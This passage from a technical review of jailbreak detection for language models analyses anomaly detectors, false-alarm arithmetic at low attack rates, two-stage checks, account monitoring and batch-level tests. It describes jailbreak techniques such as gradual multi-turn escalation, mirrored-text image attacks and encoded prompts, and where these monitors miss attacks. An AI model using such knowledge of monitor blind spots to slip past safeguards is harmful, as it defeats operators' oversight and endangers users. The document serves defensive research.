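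Despite its AUROC of 0.986, the Mahalanobis version on LLaVA flagged about 152 of the 1,000 harmless test items. Hua and colleagues had set its threshold on data held back from the training sources. Harmless items from new sources probably scored higher than those from the training sources, which would mean unfamiliarity was still causing false alarms. The false alarm rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points and a minimum of 2.8%. The researchers suspect that 2,000 examples were too few to train the network reliably.

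They suggest that an operator could set the threshold to keep false positives below 1%, and expect recall to stay high because the AUROC is high. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee high recall at that threshold, as MTK's results on suffix attacks show. A threshold that flags 1% of familiar harmless requests may also flag a much larger share of unfamiliar ones, unless the developers have fitted the detector to similar requests, as T3's developers did for OR-Bench.

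The test set was roughly balanced, with 1,000 harmless items and 900 malicious ones, unlike ordinary traffic. It also contained none of the medical questions that JailDAM had handled poorly. RCS should in principle handle the radiologist's requests better than JailDAM does, but these results do not show that it would.

### Conversations that become harmful gradually

Hua and colleagues also tested RCS on SafeMTData, a collection of conversations that begin with innocent-looking requests and become more harmful over several turns. Both versions of RCS failed to detect these attacks when the training data contained no such conversations. The researchers tried adding up to 50 examples to the training data, using a fixed test set of 100 conversations. Detection improved greatly with five to ten examples, and the detectors remained reliable on the original test data.

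They argue that recovery is fast because attacks of one kind differ from one another in only a few directions inside the model, so a few examples are enough to estimate the group's centre and shape. But the training and test conversations came from the same collection, and the harmless test data were single questions. RCS may therefore have learned partly to flag the style or format of SafeMTData. A fairer test would add harmless conversations that move gradually from one subject to another.

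Needing only five examples is an advantage over retraining a large filter. But someone has to find those examples first, and the reason for using an anomaly detector was to find attacks that nobody has labelled. RCS caught some types of attack that were absent from its training but missed this one almost completely, so its success on FigStep and altered images doesn't show that it can detect unseen attacks in general.

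A detector trained only on harmless data might have done no better than RCS, because each message in a gradual attack can look ordinary. Hua and colleagues describe these conversations as close to the harmless data. The experiment shows that training on known attacks didn't help RCS detect this new kind, but it doesn't show that leaving them out would have helped.

### Training on harmful requests but no jailbreaks

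Another way to use less information about attacks is to train on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. Liang, Xu and colleagues do this with a method called Learning to Detect, in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). They report further tests of it in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), and the two papers may be versions of one work.

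The method first uses a linear probe at each layer of the protected model to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. The researchers trained the probes on 100 pairs of harmless and plainly harmful requests, each with a matching image. A model with 32 layers therefore produces up to 32 probabilities. An autoencoder trained on 320 harmless requests then reconstructs this list, and its error is the anomaly score. Harmless requests usually get low probabilities across the layers. Jailbreaks get higher ones on average, but lower than plainly harmful requests do, perhaps because the disguise affects the model's final output more than its intermediate steps.

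This design should be less likely to flag the radiologist's request. An X-ray may produce very unusual activations, but if the probes detect no sign of harm in them, the autoencoder receives an ordinary list of low probabilities. Liang and colleagues checked this with harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, the average scores were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for MM-Vet2, their usual harmless test set. The averages for the six kinds of attack ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. The comparison did not include medical questions or harmless questions that sound dangerous. A toxicologist's question about a lethal dose might still get a high score, because the probes respond to signs of harm.

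Average AUROC on the six attacks was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models, although the method did not learn from any jailbreaks. At a 1% false-positive rate, average recall was 49% on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. Recall was zero on all three models for MML, an attack that hides a request in mirrored text inside an image, even though the AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 0.965.

Both numbers can be right because MML attacks on LLaVA scored well above most harmless requests but below a few. The attacks scored between 0.44 and 0.54, while harmless requests scored as high as 0.75. A threshold high enough to pass 99% of harmless requests was therefore above every MML attack's score. One harmless request that outscored an MML attack asked for Python code to reproduce a figure. Liang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold that flags about 10% of harmless requests, and their results imply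 that it catches more than 90% of MML attacks on LLaVA.

The result was very different with other harmless test data, even though the attacks were the same. In the *Unknown* paper, Liang and colleagues also used SEED-Bench, whose harmless questions had an average score of 0.01 on LLaVA. With these questions as the harmless test set, Learning to Detect caught every MML attack at a 1% false-positive rate, and its average AUROC was 0.9999. A claim that a detector catches unseen jailbreaks therefore means little without a description of the harmless requests used in the test.

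### Where anomaly detection ends

Learning to Detect uses an anomaly detector only as its last step. When Liang and colleagues removed the probes and gave the autoencoder raw activations, average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, worse than chance on every model. The labelled harmful requests are therefore essential to the method. The autoencoder also seemed to help, since replacing it with a separate threshold for each layer reduced AUROC to between 0.71 and 0.88. But that replacement is crude, because it flags a request if a single layer exceeds its threshold. Averaging the probes' probabilities would have been a better test of whether the method needs an anomaly detector.

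Liang and colleagues also tried training the autoencoder to rebuild plain harmful requests badly. This improved results on MML but worsened them on another attack on all three models. Average results changed little for two of the models and got worse for the third. More information about harm can therefore help with some unseen attacks while worsening results on others.

The methods in this field differ in how much their developers supply about harm:

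| Method | Information about harm |
|---|---|
| Trust the Typical | None intended |
| JailDAM | Written descriptions of harmful subjects |
| Learning to Detect | Plain harmful requests |
| MTK | Plain harmful requests |
| Mahalanobis distance in MOOD | Labelled harmful conversations, used to train the guard model |
| Representational Contrastive Scoring | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Synthetic harmful requests, responses and jailbreaks |

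RCS borrows its distance formulas from anomaly detection, but it is a learned filter by any ordinary definition, since it learns from labelled examples of harmless and harmful requests and classifies a new request by which kind it is closer to. Hua and colleagues cite Li and colleagues to explain why harmless data alone are not enough, but Li and colleagues also reject outlier exposure, which trains a model on selected outliers, as a general solution. The two positions are compatible if the goal is to recognise harm instead of novelty. Operators usually want to recognise harm, and they should then expect RCS to share the weakness of other learned filters on attacks unlike its examples.

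Learning to Detect is harder to classify. It fulfils part of the original promise, because a developer can build it before anyone has invented a particular disguise. Its tests support that part, since none of the six attacks appeared in training. They provide much less evidence about new kinds of harm. The researchers made five of the attacks from a standard set of harmful requests covering 13 subjects, and the sixth had its own requests in five categories. If a request involved a harm that the probes did not recognise, they could give it a low probability at every layer. The autoencoder would then rebuild the list of probabilities accurately, and the request would pass as easily as the radiologist's.

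## False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of the tests described so far use roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. Attacks are almost certainly much rarer in live traffic. Their rarity doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate, but it lowers precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, so operators can trust each alarm less.

### From recall to precision

Suppose a detector scores N requests and a share b of them, the base rate, are attacks. With recall r, it flags rbN of the bN attacks. With a false-positive rate f, it flags f(1 − b)N of the (1 − b)N harmless requests. Dividing the flagged attacks by everything flagged gives the precision, and N cancels:

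precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, a rate assumed here for simplicity, a million requests include 100 attacks. The best monitor in MOOD, which achieved 70% recall on jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, would raise 70 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision would be 0.7%, or one attack in every 144 alarms. At the same recall, precision would be about 6.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 87% with a rate of 0.001%.

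Better recall hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 attacks at 1% false positives would still have a precision of only 1%. The reason is clearer if the formula uses odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = b/(1 − b) × r/f

Before an alarm, the odds that a request is an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 70 here, and perfect recall would raise it only to 100. For half of the alarms to be attacks, it would have to be 9,999. At 70% recall, the detector could then flag only about one harmless request in 14,000.

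Such low rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n harmless prompts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts can't establish a rate below about 0.3%, and establishing a rate of 0.001% takes about 300,000 prompts. The 2,160 safe conversations used to set MOOD's threshold are enough for a rate of roughly 1%, but far too few for 0.001%.

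A detector can have high precision on a small, balanced test and still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes an anomaly detector for networks of connected devices, in which an alarm triggers an automatic response on the network. The test used 137 harmless windows of traffic, each about a minute long, and 118 windows with attacks. Recall was 97.46% and the false-positive rate was 2.92%, so there were 115 true alarms and 4 false ones, a precision of 97%. On a network that came under attack for one minute a week, the same rates would produce about 294 false alarms a week, or 42 a day, and one true alarm.

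### How common jailbreak attempts are

The base rate of jailbreak attempts on chatbots is uncertain. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classed 110,229 of 2.2 million public conversations, or about 5%, as jailbreak attempts. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The paper counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's messages scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Toxicity software mostly responds to abusive or obscene language, so an insult could count as a jailbreak while a polite request for a nerve agent recipe might not. The data also include about 78,000 conversations from events at the DEF CON hacker convention, where people set out to find flaws in language models.

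In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused to give, often from curiosity or for fun. The survey measured the share of users, and the share of requests depends on how often those users tried. If a quarter of users made one attempt in every 1,000 requests and the rest made none, the base rate would be 1 in 4,000. The attempts that worry an operator most, such as serious efforts to make a weapon, would be much rarer.

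The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It gives precision at 70% recall.

| Base rate | 1% false positives | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 79% | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 41% | 87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 41% |

At Creo and colleagues' attack rate of 5%, a detector with 1% false positives would be quite usable. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same detector would raise more than 1,400 false alarms for every true one. An operator who doesn't know the attack rate can estimate precision by having people check a random sample of alarms, but this takes a large sample if true alarms are very rare.

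Creo and colleagues also found little sign that everyday jailbreaks look unusual. They compared conversations on a dozen measures, including how predictable the text was to a language model, how varied its vocabulary was and how well it compressed. Of 36 comparisons between types of conversation, only three showed even a small difference. This result suggests that general measures of odd text would give a low r/f on ordinary users' jailbreak attempts, though the study's crude definition of a jailbreak weakens the evidence.

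### Axelsson's million audit records

Axelsson worked through the arithmetic of this problem for computer intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 1999, with a longer version in 2000. He imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and users, which logged a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records belonged to an intrusion.

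With one false alarm per 100,000 records, two-thirds of alarms would be genuine at perfect recall, and 58% at 70% recall. Axelsson considered this roughly the minimum that would be useful, because the site had one security officer with other duties. He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, but he concluded from research on power stations, paper mills and ships that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false.

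Axelsson also warned against judging a detector by its daily number of false alarms alone. If each group of ten records counts as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 gives 100 false alarms a day. One person could perhaps check that many, but at most two alarms a day would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring when the alarm went off.

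Axelsson compared his target with published results for detectors of the time. The anomaly detectors in one study had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Across the weaker systems, he estimated that between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would be genuine. The best signature detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the target. However, recall in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks the developers had not been given beforehand. False alarms did not rise, but he suspected this was because the harmless traffic in the test was too similar to that in the training data.

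Two other detectors that came close to the target recognised abnormal sequences of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. Axelsson did not count them among the anomaly detectors, but they relied on the idea that short sequences of calls could describe a program's normal behaviour. The researchers had tested them on just nine programs. A program that does one job makes similar calls every day, so its harmless behaviour rarely looks abnormal, but ordinary use of a general chatbot varies far more.

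Axelsson's assumptions are easy to dispute, and he called the probabilities subjective. An intruder using a stolen account might leave traces in far more than ten records, which would give a detector more chances to catch the intrusion. He also left open whether anomaly detection, however many false alarms it raised, was the only way to detect new kinds of intrusion.

### Why operators seldom deployed anomaly detectors

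By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but organisations mostly ran signature detectors. To explain this, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as anomalous.

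They also pointed out that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in most successful uses of machine learning, so detectors have to meet a much higher standard. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a reader can correct a misread letter in a scanned page. In intrusion detection, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can compromise a whole organisation.

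Ordinary network traffic makes that standard harder to reach, because it varies enormously even within one network. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change from one hour to the next for harmless reasons. Traffic totals over longer periods are more regular, but a small attack may not show up in them.

Even a correct report of unusual traffic may not help an analyst, because it describes only a statistical difference and the analyst still has to work out whether the cause was an attack, a fault or new software. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Chatbot operators have an advantage because a person or another language model can read a flagged prompt and usually tell what it asks for. They may still be unable to tell whether it is an attack if the text is encoded or the purpose of the request is unclear.

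Their last explanation was weak evaluation. Organisations rarely share real traffic because it contains private information, so researchers kept reusing a few old, simulated datasets. Jailbreak researchers have better data, including public collections of real conversations, but they often repeat the mistake by taking all their harmless prompts from one curated source. MTK's false-positive rate was much higher on real users' prompts than on curated ones.

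### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Large organisations have security operations centres, where teams of analysts investigate alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, so it reflects how the work feels more than the actual rate of false alarms.

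Many of the alarms that analysts called false were what one analyst termed "benign triggers". The detector had correctly found the activity it was designed to find, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that disagreement over whether to count benign triggers may explain why an earlier interview study found analysts largely unconcerned about false positives.

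The radiologist's X-ray is also a benign trigger. The request really is rare, so measuring rarity more accurately would not stop the alarm. However, only two of the people surveyed used tools based on machine learning, and the analysts mostly complained about badly written signatures. Signature detectors can raise benign triggers just as easily.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that the network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois raised between 2018 and 2022. The monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks.

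Precision was therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed ones count as well. Jailbreak detection has the same ambiguity. Most definitions count a prompt as an attack even if the model would have refused it anyway, but flagging such a prompt prevents no harm. An operator who counts these prompts can report respectable precision even if nearly every alarm that changes the outcome is raised against a harmless user.

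Despite all these alerts, the monitor missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. However, the researchers found that rare patterns among the alerts could help isolate the real attacks. Using anomaly detection this way is less ambitious than replacing the signatures with it, since it only has to rank alerts that the existing rules have already raised.

People can also stop responding to alarms. In 2013, new software at the American retailer Target detected malware that was stealing customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security centres avoid automatic responses because they expect too many false alarms.

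### New network attacks as out-of-distribution data

Some recent work on networks has produced much better results. In *SAFE-NID*, Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label network packets, the small units in which data travel, as harmless or malicious. They left one type of attack out of the training data at a time. For three of the types, one classifier recognised over 99% of the packets when it had trained on that type and between 0.3% and 8% when it had not.

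SAFE-NID adds a detector that uses the classifier's activations. The detector consists of two normalizing flows, models that calculate how probable a set of activations is by learning a reversible transformation between a complicated distribution and a simple bell-shaped one. Matejek and colleagues fitted one flow to harmless packets and the other to known attacks. If the classifier labels a packet harmless but the activations are improbable for a harmless packet, SAFE-NID marks the packet as novel and sends it for further investigation.

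The tests used a public dataset from 2017 with about 30 million packets. In the table, "familiar packets" are both harmless packets and known attacks. Precision is the share of flagged packets that belong to the new attack, calculated from the other columns.

| New attack | Familiar packets per new one | Recall at 5% false positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing (FTP) | 1,624 | 100% | 1.2% |
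| Password guessing (SSH) | 646 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Infiltration | 1,954 | 78% | 0.8% |

The SAFE-NID results are strong evidence that a detector can find attacks that a classifier almost completely misses. On infiltration, recall rose to 99% at a 15% false positive rate. But even in the best case, 97% of the flagged packets were familiar. For the FTP attack, SAFE-NID would flag about 1.5 million familiar packets to catch 18,000 new ones.

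A stricter threshold would improve precision, but with an AUROC of 0.994 on this attack, the average attack packet still ranks below about 187,000 of the 29 million familiar packets. Counting packets overstates the problem, because one attack produces thousands of them and an investigator needs to find only a few.

The three attacks may also be unusually easy to recognise. Most of the data in the password-guessing packets, for example, are zeros. Matejek and colleagues also report results from whichever layer of the classifier worked best. They acknowledge that some networks couldn't tolerate losing even 5% of familiar traffic.

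Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, found much worse results on a corrected version of the same dataset, using summaries of whole connections instead of packets. At a 1% false positive rate, two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless traffic caught an average of 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks across six attack families, and neither caught any password guessing, although their average AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90.

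Zaro explains that harmless traffic has a long tail of unusual connections. As with the MML attacks on LLaVA, most of the attacks had higher anomaly scores than typical harmless traffic, but not higher than the most unusual 1% of it.

Four learned classifiers did better on average, even when Zaro left the whole attack family being tested out of their training. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 76.2% of the unseen attacks. The other three caught between 22.8% and 40.2%. Results varied widely across attack families and training runs. All four caught every unseen attack that flooded a target from many computers, probably because they had trained on similar floods from single computers. One classifier caught 88% of an unseen family in one training run and none of it in the other four.

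The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap on password guessing. SAFE-NID reads activations from a classifier trained on labelled attacks, uses more detailed data and allows five times as many false positives. Matejek and colleagues also withheld only one type of password guessing at a time, leaving the other in the training data, whereas Zaro withheld both. SAFE-NID may therefore have succeeded partly because it had trained on an attack closely related to the new one.

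### Letting an alarm trigger another check

False alarms matter less if an alarm alone doesn't block a request. A detector that uses little compute can screen requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check, and the system can refuse only those the check confirms. Anthropic's production system has a similar structure, with learned monitors at both stages. Axelsson's main reason for requiring high precision at the first stage is that people lose patience with false alarms, which doesn't apply when the second check is automated.

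In the example with a million requests, a screen with 70% recall and 1% false positives would send 10,069 requests to the check. If checking a request took as much computation as answering it, total computation would rise by about 1%. Human review would be much more expensive, since spending two minutes on each flagged request would take 336 hours for every million requests screened.

The check must rarely confirm a false alarm, because 9,999 of these requests are harmless. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms, or 63 of 70. For half of the confirmed alarms to be attacks, it can confirm at most 63 of the false ones, or 0.63%. For a precision of 90%, it can confirm at most seven. The check also lowers recall from 70% to 63%, and no check can raise recall above 70%, because the screen has already missed the other 30 attacks.

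A developer might expect to meet this standard, or nearly meet it, with a check that flags 1% of ordinary harmless requests. But the screen doesn't send ordinary requests. It sends the strangest ones, and these may be the ones that the check also gets wrong. If both stages have a false-positive rate of 1% and their false alarms have a correlation of ρ, the check confirms this share of the screen's false alarms:

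0.01 + 0.99ρ

The next table shows the result for the same million requests, with the check still confirming 63 attacks.

| Correlation between false alarms | Screen's false alarms confirmed | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 595 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 2,080 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 5,049 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation between the errors of two checks removes most of the gain from adding the second. A second check that measures unfamiliarity would probably flag the radiologist for the same reason the screen did. Two detectors that read the same activations may also fail on the same inputs, as Johnston and colleagues found. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier is more promising, because the two make less similar errors.

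A learned filter can check an anomaly detector's alarms for harm instead of unfamiliarity, but it may dismiss the attacks the detector was added to catch, which are those that learned filters miss. In the *AdaptiveGuard* tests, LlamaGuard-8B flagged only 12% of requests with encoded characters. If it checked the alarms of a detector with 70% recall and caught the same share of these attacks, the whole system would catch about 8% of them, compared with 12% for the filter alone.

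One way around this is to lower the filter's threshold for requests the screen has flagged, which has much the same effect as MOOD's weighted sum of scores. Another is to give the check information the filter didn't have. It could decode the text first, read the model's response or try the suspected exploit with other harmful requests, as Piet and colleagues do. These options take more time and computation, but only about 1% of traffic would need them.

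In network security, *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a fast detector with a false-positive rate of 6.61% on one recording of network traffic. Passing its alarms to a machine-learning model cut false positives about 500-fold, to roughly 0.013%. If the combined system caught 70% of attacks and one event in 10,000 were an attack, about 35% of its alarms would be real. The reduction is useful only if the model also keeps most of the true alarms, and checking unusual prompts may be harder than checking network events.

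Human checkers make mistakes too. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases, but they could seldom justify their answers correctly. If people were right about 83% of true alarms and 83% of false ones, checking the screen's 10,069 alarms would leave 58 true alarms and about 1,700 false ones, raising precision from 0.7% to only 3.3%.

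The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after an alarm is confirmed. At 0.7% precision, blocking every flagged request would stop 143 harmless requests for each attack. Few operators would accept this to prevent rude jokes, but some might to prevent help with a biological weapon, as Anthropic's initial treatment of biology requests to Fable 5 suggests. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model disrupts harmless users less than refusing them does, so it can be worthwhile at lower precision.

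An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is too expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long the operator waits before responding to a signal. A chatbot's operator could let it answer an odd request and watch what the account does next, provided that a single answer could not do serious harm.

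## Testing many requests together

An operator who waits before acting can judge several requests together. One slightly unusual request is very weak evidence of an attack, but 50 from the same account may be strong evidence. Harmless requests mixed in with the attacks weaken that evidence faster than one might expect.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve, and one attacker's requests score half a standard deviation higher on average. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, the detector catches 3.4% of the attacks. Suppose the operator instead averages the scores of n requests from each account. If the scores are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by √n, so the attacker's average is typically 0.5√n of these smaller standard deviations above that of a harmless account. For 50 requests this is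 about 3.5, and with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless accounts, the detector catches the attacker 89% of the time.

If only a share π of the attacker's requests are attacks, the distance shrinks to

0.5 × π × √n

With one attack in every ten requests, the average of 50 requests is only 0.35 standard deviations above normal, and recall falls to 2.4%. The operator would need 5,000 requests to get recall back to 89%. Each tenfold dilution multiplies the number of requests needed by 100, so with one attack in every 10,000 requests, the operator would need five billion. Averaging can therefore work on an account used mainly for attacks, but not on an hour of traffic from all users.

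The calculation also assumes independent scores, but one person's requests usually resemble one another. The radiologist who uploads X-rays does so every day, so a longer history makes the account look more suspicious. If the scores within each account have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of an account's average never falls below about a third of a single request's, and recall in the undiluted example stays below 23% no matter how many requests the operator averages.

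### Monitoring accounts

Some patterns across an account's requests are suspicious even if each request is in ordinary language. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for many near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused, and for rapid shifts in what the user is trying to do. Automated attacks tend to produce such patterns. The genetic search described earlier tried a median of 720 candidates per request, which few harmless users would do. However, a user may also reword an innocent question several times after the model refuses it.

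A harder case is a user who obtains the parts of something harmful in separate sessions, each of which looks harmless. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found that a detector that summarized a user's history became less accurate as harmless sessions diluted the evidence. Their own detector, Magnet, instead records which harmful capabilities, from a list written by experts, the model's responses and tool calls supplied in each session. It flags the account once the capabilities recorded across all its sessions cover a chosen share of what some type of attack requires.

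Suppose an attack has four components and the chosen share is three-quarters. If an account obtained two components in March and a third in May, Magnet would flag it in May, regardless of how many harmless sessions came in between. But because nothing ever leaves the record, years of legitimate security work might eventually add enough components to get an account flagged. Magnet also detects only the types of attack on its list, so it is closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection.

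OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor accounts as well as single requests. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems analyse users' content and behaviour, and the accounts and conversations they flag are then assessed. In cybersecurity, OpenAI applies safeguards when suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic exceeds set thresholds. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against the accounts involved, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

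Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed about 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, equal to 11% of the appeals filed. These figures do not give a false-positive rate for jailbreak detection, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and many wrongly banned users may never appeal.

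### Comparing a batch with ordinary traffic

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. For a chatbot, one set is a recent batch of prompts and the other is a reference sample of ordinary traffic. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts contain encoded text. A batch of 1,000 should have about 10, and chance would produce 25 or more in fewer than one batch in 20,000. If a batch contains 25, the traffic has probably changed, even though about 10 of those prompts may be harmless.

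An operator facing a new attack doesn't know in advance to count encoded prompts, so the test has to search for the difference. Unlike a detector fitted only to harmless data, it can learn something about attacks, because the batch may contain some, although nobody has labelled them. If a share π of the batch consists of attacks and the rest resembles the reference, then

p(x | batch) / p(x | reference) = 1 − π + πΛ(x)

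where Λ(x) is the likelihood ratio, which was 100 for gibberish and 0.5 for X-rays in the earlier example. In a batch with 1% attacks, gibberish is 1.99 times as common as in the reference, while X-rays are 0.995 times as common. A two-sample test can therefore separate two features that an ordinary anomaly detector would score the same.

Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe one such test, called SparKer. It models the logarithm of this ratio as a function f, built from a handful of bell-shaped bumps. During training, the bumps move towards regions where the batch has more or fewer points than the reference. The test statistic is

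t = 2 × [sum of f(x) over the batch − w × sum of (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference]

where w corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. If f is zero everywhere, so is t. But a flexible function will always find some chance difference between two samples, so t needs calibration. Grosso and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on many batches without anomalies. The p-value of a new batch is the share of these calibration batches with a t at least as large.

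One test used samples of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, with some lines replaced by a language model's imitations. The threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of samples without imitations. When imitations made up 5% of the lines, SparKer detected them in nearly every sample, about five times as often as two standard tests did. Some of the bumps settled on repeated phrases, including one that never occurs in the poem.

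A chatbot's operator would need a far stricter threshold, because a million requests make 1,000 such batches, and a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 50 false alarms. The number of calibration batches limits how strict the threshold can be. With 300, the smallest p-value the test can support is about 0.003, which would still allow about three false alarms per million requests. Attacks are also more diluted in live traffic. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, most batches of 1,000 contain no attacks. The test is more promising for an attack campaign that fills several per cent of a batch, or for the traffic of a single large customer.

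*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies a two-sample test to a language model's activations. The test requires a reference sample without attacks but no examples of jailbreaks, and it returns a score for the batch and the features that distinguish it from the reference. The abstract reports that the calibrated test detected attacks in the llama3-jailbreaks dataset significantly better than standard two-sample tests did. The abstract describes the attacks as "heavily diluted" by harmless traffic but gives neither their share of the batches nor a detection rate, so the result does not yet show whether the test would work at realistic attack rates.

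The features that the test found divided the jailbreaks into those with elaborate scaffolding around the request and those that were direct. The same division appeared in harmless prompts. This is useful for understanding the model, but it also suggests that the test could raise false alarms if harmless users started writing more elaborate prompts.

An attack-free reference is hard to get from a live service because some attacks pass every monitor. If an attack is as common in the reference as in the batch, its ratio is 1 and the test misses it. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) warns that tests of this kind also raise false alarms over minor, harmless differences, and proposes testing whether the new sample is substantively worse than the reference rather than whether the two differ.

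Enlarging the batch helps overcome dilution, but it also makes the test more sensitive to small, harmless changes in ordinary use. Suppose the share of harmless prompts with encoded text rises from 1% to 1.1%. In a batch of 1,000, the change is too small to detect, but in a batch of a million it is about ten standard deviations.

### Persist-3

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) study a narrower question in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. Their detector, Persist-3, monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known attack method explains the recent ones. It is in effect an anomaly detector that treats known attacks as normal.

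Persist-3 reduces the protected model's activations for each prompt to at most 32 numbers and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average of each known method. Some methods vary more than others, so it converts each distance into a conformal p-value, using calibration prompts from that method:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (1 + number of calibration prompts)

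If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far from the average as the new prompt, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A prompt that came from that method would get a p-value of 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution, as long as the new prompt and the calibration prompts both come from it.

One such p-value is weak evidence, so Persist-3 averages −log p over the latest 10 prompts. The value of −log p is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 3.0 when p is 0.05, and it averages about 1 for prompts that come from the method. In the main test, the threshold was 2.556, which ten p-values of 0.077 would just exceed. A single p-value of 0.077 is unremarkable, but ten independent prompts from the method would average above the threshold only about once in 6,500 tries.

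Persist-3 computes this average for every known method and keeps the lowest, because it is enough for one known method to explain the requests well. The table gives invented averages for two known methods, A and B.

| Latest 10 prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| All from a new method | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

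The last row shows that a switch between two known methods can exceed the threshold, because neither method explains all ten prompts. To reduce chance alarms, Persist-3 requires the minimum to stay at or above the threshold for three consecutive steps, so each decision depends on the latest 12 prompts. In a test on short streams, the three-step rule allowed a lower threshold and raised detection from 37.6% to 46.6%.

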